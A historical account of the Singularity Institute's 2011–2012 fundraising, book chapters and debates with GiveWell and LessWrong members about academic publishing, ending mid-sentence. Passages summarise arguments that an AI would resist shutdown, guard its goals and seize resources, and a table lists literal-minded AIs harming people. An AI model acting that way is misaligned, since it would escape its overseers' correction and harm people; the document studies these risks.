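The summer appeal ran until 31 August. About twenty backers, including Helm, had put up $125,000 to match other people's donations. MIRI reported that other donors matched the full amount, for a total of $250,000. Muehlhauser told Anissimov that no single person gave more than $25,000 and that more than 40 gave at least $1,000. A year earlier the institute had depended on Thiel alone for $250,000, so it had made progress in finding more donors. Muehlhauser said the money would go to salaries, the Summit and a new website, and that the institute hoped to hire more researchers if enough was left over.

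The Singularity Summit in October brought in even more. Anissimov put the total at over $300,000, of which a third came from Tallinn, a third from other donors during or just after the event, and a third from tickets. By December the institute had about $500,000 in the bank and a payroll of about $350,000 a year. It had almost enough money to get through 2012 with its existing staff, but it wanted to add researchers.

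The staff set a goal of $100,000 for the winter appeal, to fund the website, new papers and the next Summit. They opened the appeal by mentioning recent books on machine ethics and robot ethics from Cambridge University Press and MIT Press. They wrote that these books showed the world was taking the subject seriously, but that they dealt only with limited kinds of AI. Donations came in slowly at first, and Helm posted the appeal on LessWrong under the title *Singularity Institute $100,000 end-of-year fundraiser only 20% filled so far* (2011).

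One reader there found the institute's plans accurate but badly presented. He objected that the Summit paid for itself, so an extra dollar would make no difference to it, and that a website redesign was not exciting. He liked the idea of a document on open problems. He thought the page should argue that the institute had an excellent team and was the best place for a donor's money, and he wrote a draft. Muehlhauser said it was good enough to use after some editing.

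Another reader advised donors to look at the GiveWell interview first. Muehlhauser replied that Murray's answers had not represented the institute well, and that the strategic plan and the video now explained how the institute would use new money. Helm, much angrier, wrote that calling this an interview with the institute was "a complete lie". He said that Karnofsky himself had picked Murray, who ran a student summer programme and knew nothing about the institute's finances.

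Karnofsky then explained that he had asked Vassar whom to meet, and Vassar had sent him to Murray. Before publishing the notes, he had sent them to Murray and, at Murray's request, to Vassar and the chief operating officer, Amy Willey, who both supplied corrections. Helm thanked him and admitted that he had not known any of this. The institute had spent months on a plan meant to make it look more open and competent, but its director of development had just accused a charity evaluator of lying because he was mistaken about his own colleagues.

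Karnofsky politely offered to discuss funding again and publish new notes. He also told Helm that his approach to charities came close to "extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence", and that he had already told the staff what kind of evidence they could produce.

The winter appeal missed its original deadline of 20 January 2012 and continued for another month. MIRI reported that it raised $143,048.84 in 56 days, well over the goal. When the appeal ended, the Springer book had still not come out.

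## The papers of 2012: two book chapters, a forecast and the delays

When the winter appeal closed in February 2012, the institute's staff had two chapters under review for the Springer volume. Muehlhauser had written one with Salamon and the other with Helm. He posted drafts of both on LessWrong, where the forum's members could read them more than a year before the book came out.

The chapter with Helm was the older project. In *Draft of Muehlhauser & Helm, 'The Singularity and Machine Ethics'*, Muehlhauser thanked someone called Kevin for suggesting in February 2011 that he send the editors an abstract. Muehlhauser had only just contacted the institute at the time. The deadline for abstracts had passed in January, so the editors were evidently flexible about it.

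### Readers correct the drafts

On 3 December 2011 Muehlhauser, posting as lukeprog, shared the opening of the overview he wrote with Salamon as *Intelligence Explosion analysis draft #2* (2011). While the referees were reading the paper, he posted the full text in *Draft of Muehlhauser & Salamon, 'Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import'*, and he replaced it with a preprint by 31 March. Readers went through the text almost line by line.

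The December draft compared AI research to digging a ditch. It said that one man's progress on the first day is a poor guide to later progress if 20 more diggers, all on amphetamines, are about to join him. A reader thought amphetamines were not very impressive and suggested backhoes, which the diggers have in the printed book. The same reader recommended a paper on the growth of disk storage, which is now in the reference list. Someone else asked what it could mean for experts to predict "better than chance", and the printed chapter compares experts with laypeople instead.

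A more serious objection concerned the definition of intelligence. Muehlhauser and Salamon defined it as the power to achieve goals in many settings, divided by the resources used. A reader pointed out that, on this definition, extra hardware makes an AI more powerful but no more intelligent. Yet the draft listed it among the reasons AIs could become more intelligent than people. Muehlhauser and Salamon conceded the point in a footnote.

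Readers also thought about reputation. One suggested a newer review of brain size and mental ability by the psychologist J. Philippe Rushton. Another agreed it was better not to cite him because "Rushton is poison", apparently a reference to his writing on race. The printed chapter cites a different psychologist.

A reader who had never read an article about AI found the discussion of Friendly AI compelling and scary, but could not see how the authors had arrived at a "significant probability" of AI this century. Another wanted a full probability distribution, but the authors kept the original wording.

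These volunteers did much of the work that referees do. But most of them already took the intelligence explosion seriously, and they were better at finding small mistakes than at testing the premises. One who did test the premises thought the section on what an AI would want contained a lot of speculation based on little evidence.

### "Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import"

Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) argued that there is a substantial chance of human-level AI before 2100, and that if it arrives, there is a good chance an intelligence explosion will follow. They also argued that an uncontrolled explosion could destroy everything people value, and that a controlled one would do enormous good.

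They began by reviewing ways to predict when AI will arrive, and found none of them reliable. One method uses only the time that has passed. It treats each year as the toss of a weighted coin, with AI arriving the first time the coin lands heads. Nobody knows the weighting, but there had been 56 years of tails since the Dartmouth conference of 1956, where AI began as a field. If the chance of heads were 90% a year, the probability of such a run would be 0.1 to the power of 56, or practically zero. With a 10% chance it would be 0.9 to the power of 56, or about 0.3%, and with a 1% chance about 57%. The long wait is strong evidence against AI arriving next year, but it hardly helps to choose between a wait of 200 years and one of two million. They offered this model only as a starting point.

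They then listed what might slow research down or speed it up. Computer hardware might stop improving, later discoveries might be harder than earlier ones, and people might decide not to build AI at all. But better algorithms can replace a great deal of hardware. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue needed about 1.5 trillion instructions per second to play chess at Garry Kasparov's level. Six years later a program called Deep Junior needed a hundredth of that.

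Muehlhauser and Salamon concluded that nobody should be 90% confident either that AI will arrive this century or that it won't. They called this claim, which rules out only the extremes, reasonable but not scientific. Some of their evidence was also a weak guide to dates. They cited AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical description of an ideal learning agent, as one of the difficult breakthroughs already made. No computer can run AIXI, although a simplified version had learned to play Pac-Man.

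The second claim rests on the advantages of software over brains. An AI can run on as much hardware as its owners can buy. Its designers can edit it, test the result and copy the best version onto every machine. Nerve fibres carry signals at no more than 75 metres per second, a limit computers don't have. A LessWrong reader raised an objection that the printed chapter does not address. The reader doubted that copying would help research as much as the authors thought, because copies share the same blind spots, and a billion Einsteins might all ignore quantum physics.

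An AI also has a reason to improve itself, whatever its goal, because a more intelligent AI will be better at reaching it. For similar reasons it will try to stay in existence, keep its goal unchanged and acquire resources. The argument comes from Omohundro and Bostrom. It is stronger than the one Goertzel had pieced together in 2010, which relied on the odds that a randomly chosen mind would care about people. In the newer argument, almost any goal gives the AI a motive to take what people need.

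In a footnote, they used Hanson's work to explain why progress might speed up suddenly. Suppose an AI does some of the work of designing AI almost instantly and leaves the rest to people. When its share rises from 50% to 51%, the human share falls from 50% to 49%, and the work goes slightly faster. When its share rises from 98% to 99%, the human share falls from 2% to 1%, and the work goes about twice as fast. At 100%, human work no longer slows the process.

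The authors did not estimate how fast the whole process would be. They mentioned significant debate about its speed but said they would not discuss it. This left open one of the main points Goertzel had disputed.

They recommended "differential intellectual progress", which means solving the problems of AI safety before those of making AI more capable. They considered Goertzel's proposal for a "Nanny AI" that would hold back more advanced systems while people decided what to build. They suspected that anyone able to build a safe Nanny AI could also build a Friendly AI, because both need precisely specified goals that survive self-modification.

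In *Singularity Hypotheses*, Eden, Moor and colleagues put Muehlhauser and Salamon's chapter directly after their own introduction. The chapter has 18 pages of text, with 28 footnotes, and eight pages of references. Muehlhauser and Salamon used the notes to answer published critics. The computer scientist Drew McDermott, for instance, had argued that no method could keep producing better AIs in the sense Chalmers needed unless a large class of apparently hard problems turned out to be easy. They replied that an AI only has to do far better than humans, not solve every problem in that class.

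Academic caution affected what the authors wrote about timing more than what they wrote about danger. They would not give a probability for AI this century, but they wrote that human extinction was the "default outcome" of advanced AI. They thanked Chalmers, Bostrom, Hutter, several colleagues and the anonymous reviewers for comments. Muehlhauser soon wrote more about the reviewers on LessWrong.

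### Hanson's commentary

The editors printed short critical replies after most chapters, and the economist Robin Hanson wrote the reply to Muehlhauser and Salamon. He had debated the intelligence explosion with Yudkowsky at length in 2008, on the blog they then shared.

Hanson thought the concerns in the chapter had little to do with AI. He wrote that human power has grown throughout history, and that the growth has sped up in large jumps such as farming and industry. Values have changed faster when power has grown faster, so old people live to see more and more young people who are more powerful than they are and want different things. He quoted the chapter's warning about machines but replaced "machines" with "descendants". He thought it mattered little whether the descendants were made of metal or meat.

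He compared the proposed remedy to political repression. Just as totalitarian governments give up economic growth to keep control of society, what he called "value totalitarians" would give up growth in human abilities until they had total control over what future minds want. He doubted that this was feasible, because designs with clearly readable goals would have to be among the first efficient AIs, and either every team would have to choose good values or the first to succeed would have to stop all the others. He was wary of anyone having that much power, but he still thought the idea deserved to be among the options.

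In a footnote, the authors had already replied to a similar argument by Hanson. They wrote that earlier conflicts between generations had at worst destroyed particular peoples, but this one might end the human species. This is a good answer to the claim that nothing is new, but it does not address Hanson's worry about the team that gets to stop everyone else. They had themselves listed, as an advantage of Friendly AI, that it could permanently prevent the creation of unsafe AIs.

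Someone later reposted the commentary on LessWrong as *2012 Robin Hanson comment on "Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import"* and added a short reply on the authors' behalf. The poster argued that people could also call a nuclear weapon or a computer virus a descendant but would not treat it like a child, so Hanson needed to show that AIs resemble children in the ways that matter. One commenter thought that Hanson had misread the chapter and that its warning covered only vaguely brain-inspired AI, not human minds copied into computers. But Hanson had read it correctly, since the printed sentence explicitly includes whole brain emulations among the systems that may have no clear place to put desirable goals.

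Hanson had evidently worked from a draft. He quoted the authors as fearing machines with superior "social charisma", but the printed chapter has "social aptitude" and lacks another clause he quoted.

### "The Singularity and Machine Ethics"

Standard terms help academics more than they help the general public. Muehlhauser and Helm (2011) published the abstract of *The Singularity and Machine Ethics* on the book's blog that November. They promised to show that human values are complex by using "intuition pumps", the philosopher Daniel Dennett's name for thought experiments designed to bring out an intuition. The only person to comment took the term to mean a mechanism by which the AI's morality could evolve, and thought it was a cool idea.

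The full chapter, *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (Muehlhauser and Helm 2012), started with the word "intelligence". Most people associate it with good qualities such as honesty, so they expect a very intelligent machine to be good as well. Muehlhauser and Helm instead used "machine superoptimizer", meaning a machine extremely capable of achieving its goals, whatever they are. In March 2011 Muehlhauser had advised writers to use a field's existing vocabulary unless they could show that a new term was better, and he and Helm did argue for this one. One LessWrong reader promised to adopt it, and another thought "superintelligence" was fine.

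They then imagined an immensely powerful "Golem Genie" that takes every instruction literally and will return in 50 years to enforce one moral theory throughout the universe forever. Philosophers have not agreed on a theory in more than two thousand years, so 50 more may not be enough. A superoptimizer would present the same problem.

| Instruction | What the machine might do |
|---|---|
| Maximise pleasure | Fill its surroundings with tiny digital minds that repeat one very pleasant experience |
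| Minimise human suffering | Kill everyone painlessly |
| Satisfy people's desires | Rewire people's brains so that they want only to lie on the ground |
| Follow rules that conflict with its goals | Delete the rules, or build another machine without them |
| Learn ethics from examples | Learn the wrong principle from a coincidence in the examples |

The third row depends on the argument that a machine whose only goal is to satisfy desires could do so more easily by changing what people want. People have contradictory desires, and satisfying one person's often frustrates another's, so no world could satisfy everyone as they are now.

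For the last row, the authors quoted a story about an army that trained a neural network to spot tanks in a forest. The network did well at first, even on photographs it had not been trained on, but failed on a new set from the same forest. Somebody then noticed that the original photographs with tanks were from a sunny day and those without were from a cloudy one, so the network had learned to recognise shadows. The story may be a legend, but machine-learning systems do make this kind of mistake.

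Muehlhauser and Helm admitted that they had not tested every moral theory and invited readers to try others. They also looked for firmer evidence in cognitive science. In one experiment, researchers showed men photographs of two women, asked which was more attractive and handed over the chosen photograph, but sometimes secretly swapped it for the other one. Few of the men noticed the swap, and those who didn't readily explained why they preferred the face they had just rejected. If people know so little about their own preferences, they cannot simply write them down for a machine. Muehlhauser and Helm also cited studies in which smells or a feeling of cleanliness changed people's moral judgements, though later researchers had trouble reproducing some well-known results in this area.

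They proposed basing an AI's goals on an idealized preference theory and presented Yudkowsky's CEV as one example. They stressed that people also have desires about their own desires. For example, someone who longs for cake but wishes she didn't might not long for it under ideal conditions. This was close to the rewriting of CEV that Muehlhauser had sketched in March 2011. They cited Berridge on pleasure, Schroeder on desire and Sobel on informed preferences, all of whom he had mentioned then.

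He had also imagined an academic who would stop reading Yudkowsky's essay because it answered none of the standard objections to such theories. The new chapter would have only partly satisfied that reader. Muehlhauser and Helm asked whose values to extrapolate, by what method, and whether different people's values would converge, but left most of this to other researchers. They did call the phrase about people having "grown up farther together" especially vulnerable.

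Their most concrete suggestion came from neuroscience. The brain seems to have at least two systems for valuing things. One favours actions that brought a reward before, and the other values actions by their likely results. People's choices may be inconsistent because the two systems conflict. If the second is more consistent, they suggested, researchers might be able to extract a person's values from it directly instead of inferring them from inconsistent behaviour.

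One LessWrong reader felt a "strange sense of calm" on reading the draft, because the institute finally had people who could write a good introduction and might now interest enough academics to make a difference. Others complained that the paper spent a long time on the problem, said little about solutions and "just ends". They also complained that the Golem Genie appeared and was then forgotten, but it stayed in the paper.

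### Contractors, templates and co-authors

The institute had a small staff and wanted to produce more papers. On Helm's advice, it planned for contractors and volunteers, most of them remote, to put in most of its working hours, according to MIRI's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Progress Report, February 2012* (2012). They would include researchers, editors, assistants and people to typeset papers in LaTeX, the standard software for technical documents. The core staff would do only the work that needed their rare expertise.

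By March these remote collaborators were converting the institute's old articles to a common template, which made years of web documents look like a single series of research papers. They were also summarising the literature on mental biases and collecting predictions about AI. Muehlhauser published a list of forthcoming and desired articles on AI risk, a list of journals that might accept them and, in April, a bibliography of the subject.

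The collection of predictions soon led to research. Kaj Sotala, a former Visiting Fellow based in Helsinki, analysed 257 of them with Stuart Armstrong of the Future of Humanity Institute. They tested the "Maes–Garreau law", the idea that people predict AI will arrive just within their own lifetimes. The collaborators' searches let them settle this question by counting, which was rare in the field. They found no sign of the law, the staff reported in MIRI's *September 2012 Newsletter* (2012). More than a third of the forecasters expected AI in 16 to 25 years, whatever their age.

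Other work cost more. In February the institute gave the philosopher Rachael Briggs $20,000 to write a paper on Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory. *The Philosopher's Annual* had twice named one of her papers among the ten best of the year. The grant was more than half of Salamon's annual salary a year earlier, but it paid for the work of a trained philosopher who already knew how to write for journals. It was also a version of Yudkowsky's suggestion that the institute pay an academic to write papers.

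Muehlhauser also relied on co-authors. In April he was working with them on nearly a dozen papers, according to the *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Progress Report, April 2012* (2012). He and Bostrom wrote an article on Friendly AI for *Communications of the ACM*, the magazine of the largest professional society for computer scientists. The staff already described it as forthcoming there in February, but Muehlhauser did not submit it until March. A later list gives "Why We Need Friendly AI", by the same two men, as forthcoming in *Think*, a philosophy journal for general readers. If this was the same article, the institute had lost a good chance to reach the AI researchers whom Yudkowsky considered part of its real audience.

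### Journals and research associates

Shulman and Bostrom did publish a journal article, "How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?", which appeared in the *Journal of Consciousness Studies* in 2012. They examined a common argument that if blind evolution could produce human intelligence, engineers should be able to do it too. But people would observe that intelligence had evolved on their planet however unlikely that was. Even if it evolved on only one planet in a trillion, anyone who wondered about it would live on one of those planets. The human case alone is therefore poor evidence that intelligence evolves easily.

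Shulman and Bostrom looked for evidence that avoids this problem, such as complex abilities that evolved separately in animals only distantly related to humans. They concluded that the argument from evolution might still hold, wholly or in part, depending on unsettled questions about how to reason from one's own existence. Muehlhauser and Salamon cited the paper in their survey of forecasting methods.

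The journal's prestige was less clear. Earlier that year it had devoted a special issue to the singularity, which LessWrong's members discussed in *Journal of Consciousness Studies issue on the Singularity* (2012). They were appalled by a contribution from the physicist Frank Tipler, who tried to derive an ethical system from a remark by Richard Feynman. One member wondered whether the institute gained anything by appearing in philosophy journals alongside papers like this. Another drew the opposite lesson, that if such a paper could pass peer review, academics must think even less of authors who had never tried. A third explained that editors often invite the responses in special issues and check them lightly, but did not know whether this journal had done so.

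The special issue also included a paper by the famous philosopher Daniel Dennett. Wei Dai reported that Dennett quickly dismissed the singularity as a distraction from a more serious threat, the internet, and spent the rest of the paper on Chalmers's views about the mind.

The institute's research associates, outside researchers without a staff salary, published as much as the staff that year. One of them, Joshua Fox, wrote two papers with Roman Yampolskiy, another former Visiting Fellow. In "Safety Engineering for Artificial General Intelligence", for the philosophy journal *Topoi*, they argued that research on narrow AI such as spellcheckers was ethical, but that work on general AI without a safety design was not. They wanted review boards to oversee general AI research. A LessWrong reader objected that restricting careful researchers would let someone else build the technology first, and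 asked who would make sure the boards were trustworthy.

Fox and Yampolskiy wrote their other paper for the Springer volume, arguing that human minds are a tiny fraction of possible minds, so people should not expect a superintelligence to think or want as humans do. Two more associates, Daniel Dewey and Bill Hibbard, wrote three papers between them for AGI-12, that year's conference on general AI. These papers were closer to the technical work that quartz had asked for in November. Dewey's results included a theorem about how to represent decisions, and Hibbard worked on designs for AIs that would avoid unintended behaviour.

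### Counting the publications

MIRI (2012) opened its March report with the "fun fact of the day" that the institute's research fellows and associates had more peer-reviewed publications forthcoming in 2012 than in all earlier years combined. The staff repeated the claim in September. According to a list on LessWrong, fellows and associates had published 5 papers from 2000 to 2011 and expected 8 in 2012. Staff accounted for 4 papers in each period, so their own output in 2012 would only equal their earlier total.

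The staff later updated the list, because publishers' delays had pushed several papers past the end of 2012.

| Group and period | Journal articles | Book chapters | Conference proceedings | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff, 2000–2011 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Staff, 2012, expected in spring | 1 | 3 | 0 | 4 |
| Staff, 2012, after the update | 3 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Associates, 2012, after the update | 1 | 0 | 3 | 4 |

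The totals did not change, but only Shulman and Bostrom's article remained from the staff papers on the spring list. Both Springer chapters slipped to 2013. By then the staff also expected Bostrom and Yudkowsky's chapter on the ethics of AI, for a Cambridge handbook, in 2013, but the handbook came out in 2014. That chapter was already late in 2012, since the heading of Bostrom and Yudkowsky's (2011) draft, *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, gives 2011 as the year of publication.

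Sotala was an author of all three replacements. Two were articles in the *International Journal of Machine Consciousness*, one on the advantages of digital minds and the other on joining minds through brain uploading. The third was his study with Armstrong, in the proceedings of the Beyond AI conference. Both journal articles were already forthcoming when the institute made him a research associate in April, and it didn't announce his appointment as a full-time fellow until September. If the journal articles had counted as an associate's work, the staff would have had two publications in 2012.

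The staff had still made progress. Yudkowsky had written all four of their earlier papers, and none was in a journal. In 2012 staff members published three journal articles, although one was written with Bostrom and the other two were under way before their author joined the staff.

The comparison with earlier years is more doubtful. The institute's count left out the four conference papers of 2009 and at least two from 2010. Including them would bring the total for 2000 to 2011 to at least 11, which is more than 8. Some of those conferences may have reviewed only abstracts, which would be a fair reason to exclude them, but the staff counted four conference papers for 2012.

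### A 2012 book published in 2013

The Springer volume, *Singularity Hypotheses*, has a 2012 copyright, and people usually cite its chapters with that date. But Springer's catalogue page dates the ebook to 3 April 2013 and the hardcover to 13 April. Muehlhauser and Salamon's chapter also suggests a 2013 publication. It gives their employer as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a name the charity adopted only that year, beside an email address at singularity.org.

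The finished book therefore appeared about 26 months after someone suggested that Muehlhauser send an abstract. This was longer than the delay of up to two years he had complained about in December 2011, though his figure did not include the time spent writing. The wait did little harm to readers, who had been able to download preprints of both chapters since March 2012. It mattered more to the institute, which wanted the credit that comes with publication. By April 2013 Salamon had left the institute's research staff.

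The staff announced the book on 25 April in MIRI's *"Singularity Hypotheses" Published* (2013). They counted four of its 20 chapters as the work of the institute's researchers and associates. One was Fox and Yampolskiy's, and another was a shortened version of Yudkowsky's 2008 Oxford chapter on AI. Shulman and Armstrong's paper on arms races, which the staff were still preparing in December 2011, is not in the book. The institute had promised donors three staff chapters, and could say it had delivered them only if it counted Yudkowsky's old one.

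Muehlhauser and Helm's chapter appears in the book as "The Singularity and Machine Ethics", but the announcement used the title "Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics". They had changed the title and made other minor changes in the version on the institute's website, so the chapter circulates under both names.

The book gave the institute's views a place in an academic debate. Yudkowsky and Anissimov wrote replies to two of the sceptical chapters, and Colin Allen, whose work on "computational ethics" Muehlhauser had wanted to cite, commented on Yudkowsky's chapter. Hutter, quoted on Springer's page, said that the singularity had finally become an acceptable topic, but he was a sympathetic reader, since Muehlhauser and Salamon had praised his work and thanked him for comments. A reviewer on the Bayesian Investor blog was less enthusiastic. In a post titled *Singularity Hypotheses* (2013),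 he found the papers of "widely varying quality" and thought that several chapters resembled cautious versions of LessWrong.

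## May and June 2012: the dispute over what papers are for

In February 2011 Karnofsky told the institute's staff that he would hold back until he saw impressive achievements. He was still waiting on 11 May 2012, when he wrote on LessWrong, in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (Karnofsky 2012), that GiveWell would not recommend the institute and that withholding money would probably do more for its mission than donating. In June a LessWrong member, Alyssa Vance, argued on the forum that academic papers are a terrible way to discuss Friendly AI. Muehlhauser's replies to her contain his clearest explanation of why the institute was writing papers.

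### The evidence Karnofsky wanted

GiveWell had previously kept to areas such as international aid, but a new project, GiveWell Labs, allowed it to consider any charity. So many people had asked about the institute that Karnofsky felt he should explain his view. He showed a draft to Muehlhauser, who answered that the complaints were either correct, especially those about past competence, or mistaken in ways the institute had not addressed in "clear argumentative writing". Karnofsky counted this answer as a significant point in the institute's favour.

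In 2011 Karnofsky had thought he knew too little about AI for his objections to carry much weight. Since then he had read most of the Sequences and talked at length with the institute's supporters and with sceptics he considered well informed. He now believed his objections were serious and that nothing the institute had published answered them clearly.

One of them concerned the difference between a "tool" and an "agent". Google Maps scores possible routes and displays the best one, but the driver decides whether to take it. Karnofsky called this kind of software a tool. An agent would choose a plan and carry it out itself. He thought engineers could probably build even a very advanced AI as a tool, which would be much safer, and he could find almost nothing by the institute that argued otherwise.

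Supporters had sent Karnofsky to Muehlhauser and Salamon's chapter for the Springer volume as the clearest recent statement of the institute's basic position. The chapter briefly mentions an AI that only answers questions, and cites a paper by Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom on the dangers of building one. Karnofsky found that this paper assumed such an AI would be an agent trapped in a box, and the rest of the chapter seemed to him to assume an agent too. The institute had written an academic paper with plenty of references and sent it to referees, but it still had no answer for a sceptic it had known about for over a year. Referees mostly judge the argument they are given, and these had no special reason to ask Karnofsky's question.

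Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser eventually answered him on LessWrong rather than in a journal. They argued that tools have hidden dangers too, that some team would build an agent anyway, and that both designs need the same experts.

The second half of the critique was about the institute as an organisation. Refereed papers could have addressed some of Karnofsky's complaints better than others.

| What Karnofsky wanted | What he found in 2012 | What refereed papers could have done |
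|---|---|---|
| Clear answers to his main objections | Vague arguments that skipped steps | Helped only if they took up those objections, which a web page could also do |
| Impressive endorsements | No statement from Thiel or Kurzweil agreeing with the institute's specific views | Helped indirectly, by drawing experts into the debate |
| Tests the institute could fail | No clear measures of success | Helped somewhat, since referees can reject a paper |
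| Objectively impressive achievements, such as commercial success, major awards or clear innovations | Too few for such ambitious goals | Helped little, unless a paper was outstanding |
| Work that matched the mission | Few publications per person, and a lot of blogging and rationality training | Helped directly, if they advanced the research |

He welcomed the strategic plan and the monthly reports as steps towards openness. But he thought the institute had committed itself only to basic tasks, such as designing a new website, and to "very vague goals such as 'publish more papers'". This criticism was fair, because the plan did not say how many papers the institute would publish. If the staff had promised two articles in named journals by the end of 2013, donors could have checked whether they succeeded.

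Papers were only one way the staff had proposed to prove themselves. In 2011 they had also told Karnofsky about Vassar's idea for a "Persistent Problems Group", a panel of recognised experts who would make sense of the research on confusing subjects such as nutrition. They hoped the group would show that they were good at weighing evidence in general. Vassar had since turned to his medical company.

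Donors also wanted evidence about how the institute handled its money. Karnofsky was troubled by the 2009 theft, which had cost the institute more than a fifth of that year's budget. In the comments on Muehlhauser's full response, *Reply to Holden on the Singularity Institute*, a reader reported that a friend studying accounting and finance had said he would never donate to a charity without independently audited accounts. Muehlhauser answered that the institute was hiring a bookkeeper so that an accountant could audit it, and that this too required donations.

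Muehlhauser wrote frankly about the institute's past management in the comments on *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*. He said the donor database, expense tracking and strategic plan were all standard advice from *Nonprofits for Dummies*. When he became director and called the institute's advisers, most told him that nobody there had ever asked for their advice before.

One insider recalled that the Visiting Fellows programme gave its guests points for writing conference papers or collecting other members' votes on LessWrong, but none for improving how the institute ran. If this is right, the institute had for years rewarded people for writing papers while neglecting the everyday competence that Karnofsky found missing.

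### An institute without Oxford's record

In his *Reply to Holden on the Singularity Institute*, Muehlhauser admitted that the institute lacked the publishing output and university credibility of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. He said that anyone who makes forecasts 30 years ahead will find it hard to get quick tests of success. But the Oxford group did the same kind of work and had won outside recognition, including many peer-reviewed papers and some major awards for Bostrom. Muehlhauser dismissed Karnofsky's suggestion of commercial products as a distraction from the mission. That left papers as the obvious way for the institute to earn similar recognition.

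He also mentioned that the latest edition of the leading AI textbook had several pages on AI risk and Friendly AI, a success that had not required any journal articles. The book discussed the work of Yudkowsky and Omohundro but left out machine ethics, an older and much larger academic field. This was better evidence of influence on AI researchers than the institute's publication count, though it was only one book.

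Muehlhauser offered the Sequences, Yudkowsky's *Harry Potter* fan fiction and the Singularity Summit as the institute's own achievements. Karnofsky had enjoyed all three but did not think they were enough. He replied that a charity with a broad mission has to be more impressive overall, because outsiders have no clear results to judge it by. A group that worked only on how to give an AI a safe goal could say what it expected to produce, and critics could examine the results.

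Papers would therefore have mattered more if the institute had done only research. The staff were moving towards that by handing their rationality training to a separate organisation. Muehlhauser explained that they had spent most of their time building a movement because a serious Friendly AI team would need at least a few million dollars a year and a pool of interested people large enough to include some exceptional mathematicians.

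### Vance's eleven arguments

Vance began by conceding, "I won't try to argue that papers aren't worth publishing." She mentioned prestige in certain communities and promises to grant agencies as possible reasons to publish, and said she had not examined them all. She objected that papers work badly as a forum, a place where people read each other's ideas, criticise them and build on them.

Muehlhauser agreed that almost all discussion of Friendly AI took place elsewhere. The day before, he had talked about it for three hours with Yudkowsky, Salamon and Paul Christiano, a young computer scientist. They had covered more ground than a 20-page paper could, because they shared a lot of background that nobody had written up. But he disagreed with most of her eleven arguments, which fall into seven groups.

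| Subject | Vance's arguments | Muehlhauser's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Papers take months to write and months more to publish | The institute posts most papers online as soon as they are written |
| Access and readership | Journals commonly charge $30 or more per article, hardly anyone reads papers, and it is difficult to make people start | The institute's papers are free on its website, and some busy people prefer papers to blog posts |
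| Persuasion | Philosophical papers rarely convince anyone, and papers state a conclusion before arguing for it | Papers strongly influenced several important people (he did not answer the second point) |
| Prestige | Papers impress only a small part of society | The institute cares unusually much about that part |
| Conformity | Academia weeds out unusual people and ideas | Plenty of journals would probably take the institute's papers |
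| Origins | Neither the community nor its ideas came from academia | Some important people did come through papers, and every new field starts in conversation |
| Refereeing | Journals reject good papers, miss obvious errors and favour prestigious universities | This is sometimes a problem, but reviewers improved his two Springer chapters |

On speed, Vance compared publishing an idea to releasing software, since the author learns about mistakes only after other people have it. A recent example was Yudkowsky's reply to Karnofsky's critique. Both were long, formal documents, and the reply took about three weeks, which was faster than any journal could have managed. Muehlhauser's practice of posting papers early avoided the wait for publication, but it did not make papers any quicker to write, and he still had dozens that no one had started.

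Several academics thought Vance had misunderstood what papers are for. They said that researchers discuss new work at conferences, by email and in drafts, and publish later so that everyone can refer to the same finished version. One of the academics, a psychologist who was about to visit the new rationality organisation about a job, accepted some of Vance's complaints. The psychologist wrote that academics hate the charges too and that universities had been slow to use the web for discussion, but that it is much easier to trace how an argument developed through old papers than through a blog.

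Muehlhauser said that far more people read the institute's papers on its website than in the journals and books that published them. Vance asked why the staff then bothered with journals. Other readers gave the best answers. They said that academics would rather cite a journal article than a web page, and that anyone who surveys the literature of such a small field has to find each paper and read it, or at least claim to have. They also said that authors who publish enough are asked to referee other people's work, which would give the institute some say over what appeared in the field.

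Vance's argument about persuasion was more specific to the institute. She often read medical papers to learn how many patients a drug had cured. But most of the institute's recent papers contained only informal philosophical arguments, with no experiments or theorems. She could not remember a paper ever convincing her of an argument of that kind. Muehlhauser told her not to generalise from one example. She answered that she was drawing on thousands of arguments she had accepted over the years, and he conceded the point.

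His complaint about Hanson and Yudkowsky's 2008 debate on the intelligence explosion was a better reply. He said that readers could interpret every other paragraph in five ways and had no references to check. Clear sections and citations at least let readers see which claims need more evidence. But an academic style can also put people off, as it did when Muehlhauser used it to answer Karnofsky. One reader told him that Karnofsky "wrote an intriguing short story, you wrote a dry paper". The reader found Muehlhauser's answer less cohesive than Karnofsky's post and complained that it kept referring to material that was somewhere else or not yet written.

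Vance also objected that a paper gives its conclusion in the abstract and then defends it. Yudkowsky had taught LessWrong's members to distrust this, because arguments that someone collects after choosing a conclusion do not make it more likely to be true. Several researchers pointed out that they write the abstract last. One thought the real problem was that journals are reluctant to print negative results, which tempts authors to make their findings look better than they are.

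### Would referees be fair to the institute?

According to Vance, most journals tell referees who wrote a paper, which puts authors from outside famous universities at a disadvantage. In March 2011 a commenter had told Muehlhauser the opposite. Philosophy journals often hide the author's name from referees, while many science journals do not.

By June 2012 Muehlhauser had received both useful and useless comments from the reviewers of his Springer chapters. He used the good ones, ignored the rest and thought the chapters were significantly better as a result, though six months earlier he had dismissed such revisions as "tweaking".

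Vance had just heard from a graduate student who had spent hundreds of hours over a year getting something published. She asked why more academics didn't try another journal if it was so easy. Muehlhauser replied that students have to satisfy their advisers or publish in particular journals, but the institute's researchers did not. If a journal demanded 30 hours of revisions that did not improve a paper, they would submit it elsewhere.

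This was an advantage for authors whose salaries came from donors. But the most demanding journals are often the ones whose approval impresses strangers, and the Springer editors had been sympathetic to the subject from the start. Muehlhauser also reported that *Communications of the ACM* might reject his article with Bostrom as too philosophical, and that the magazine did not give them enough space to answer every common objection. They could publish the article elsewhere, but perhaps fewer computer scientists would see it.

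LessWrong members discussed the quality of refereeing again in a later thread. One argued that Albert Einstein had needed only one editor to like his papers, while a modern author must in practice satisfy every referee, so bold work suffers. Another replied that no single referee normally has a veto. If referees disagree, the editor decides, sometimes after consulting additional referees.

### Muehlhauser's five purposes

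After Muehlhauser's first reply, Vance asked him what he thought the institute's papers were for. He gave five purposes:

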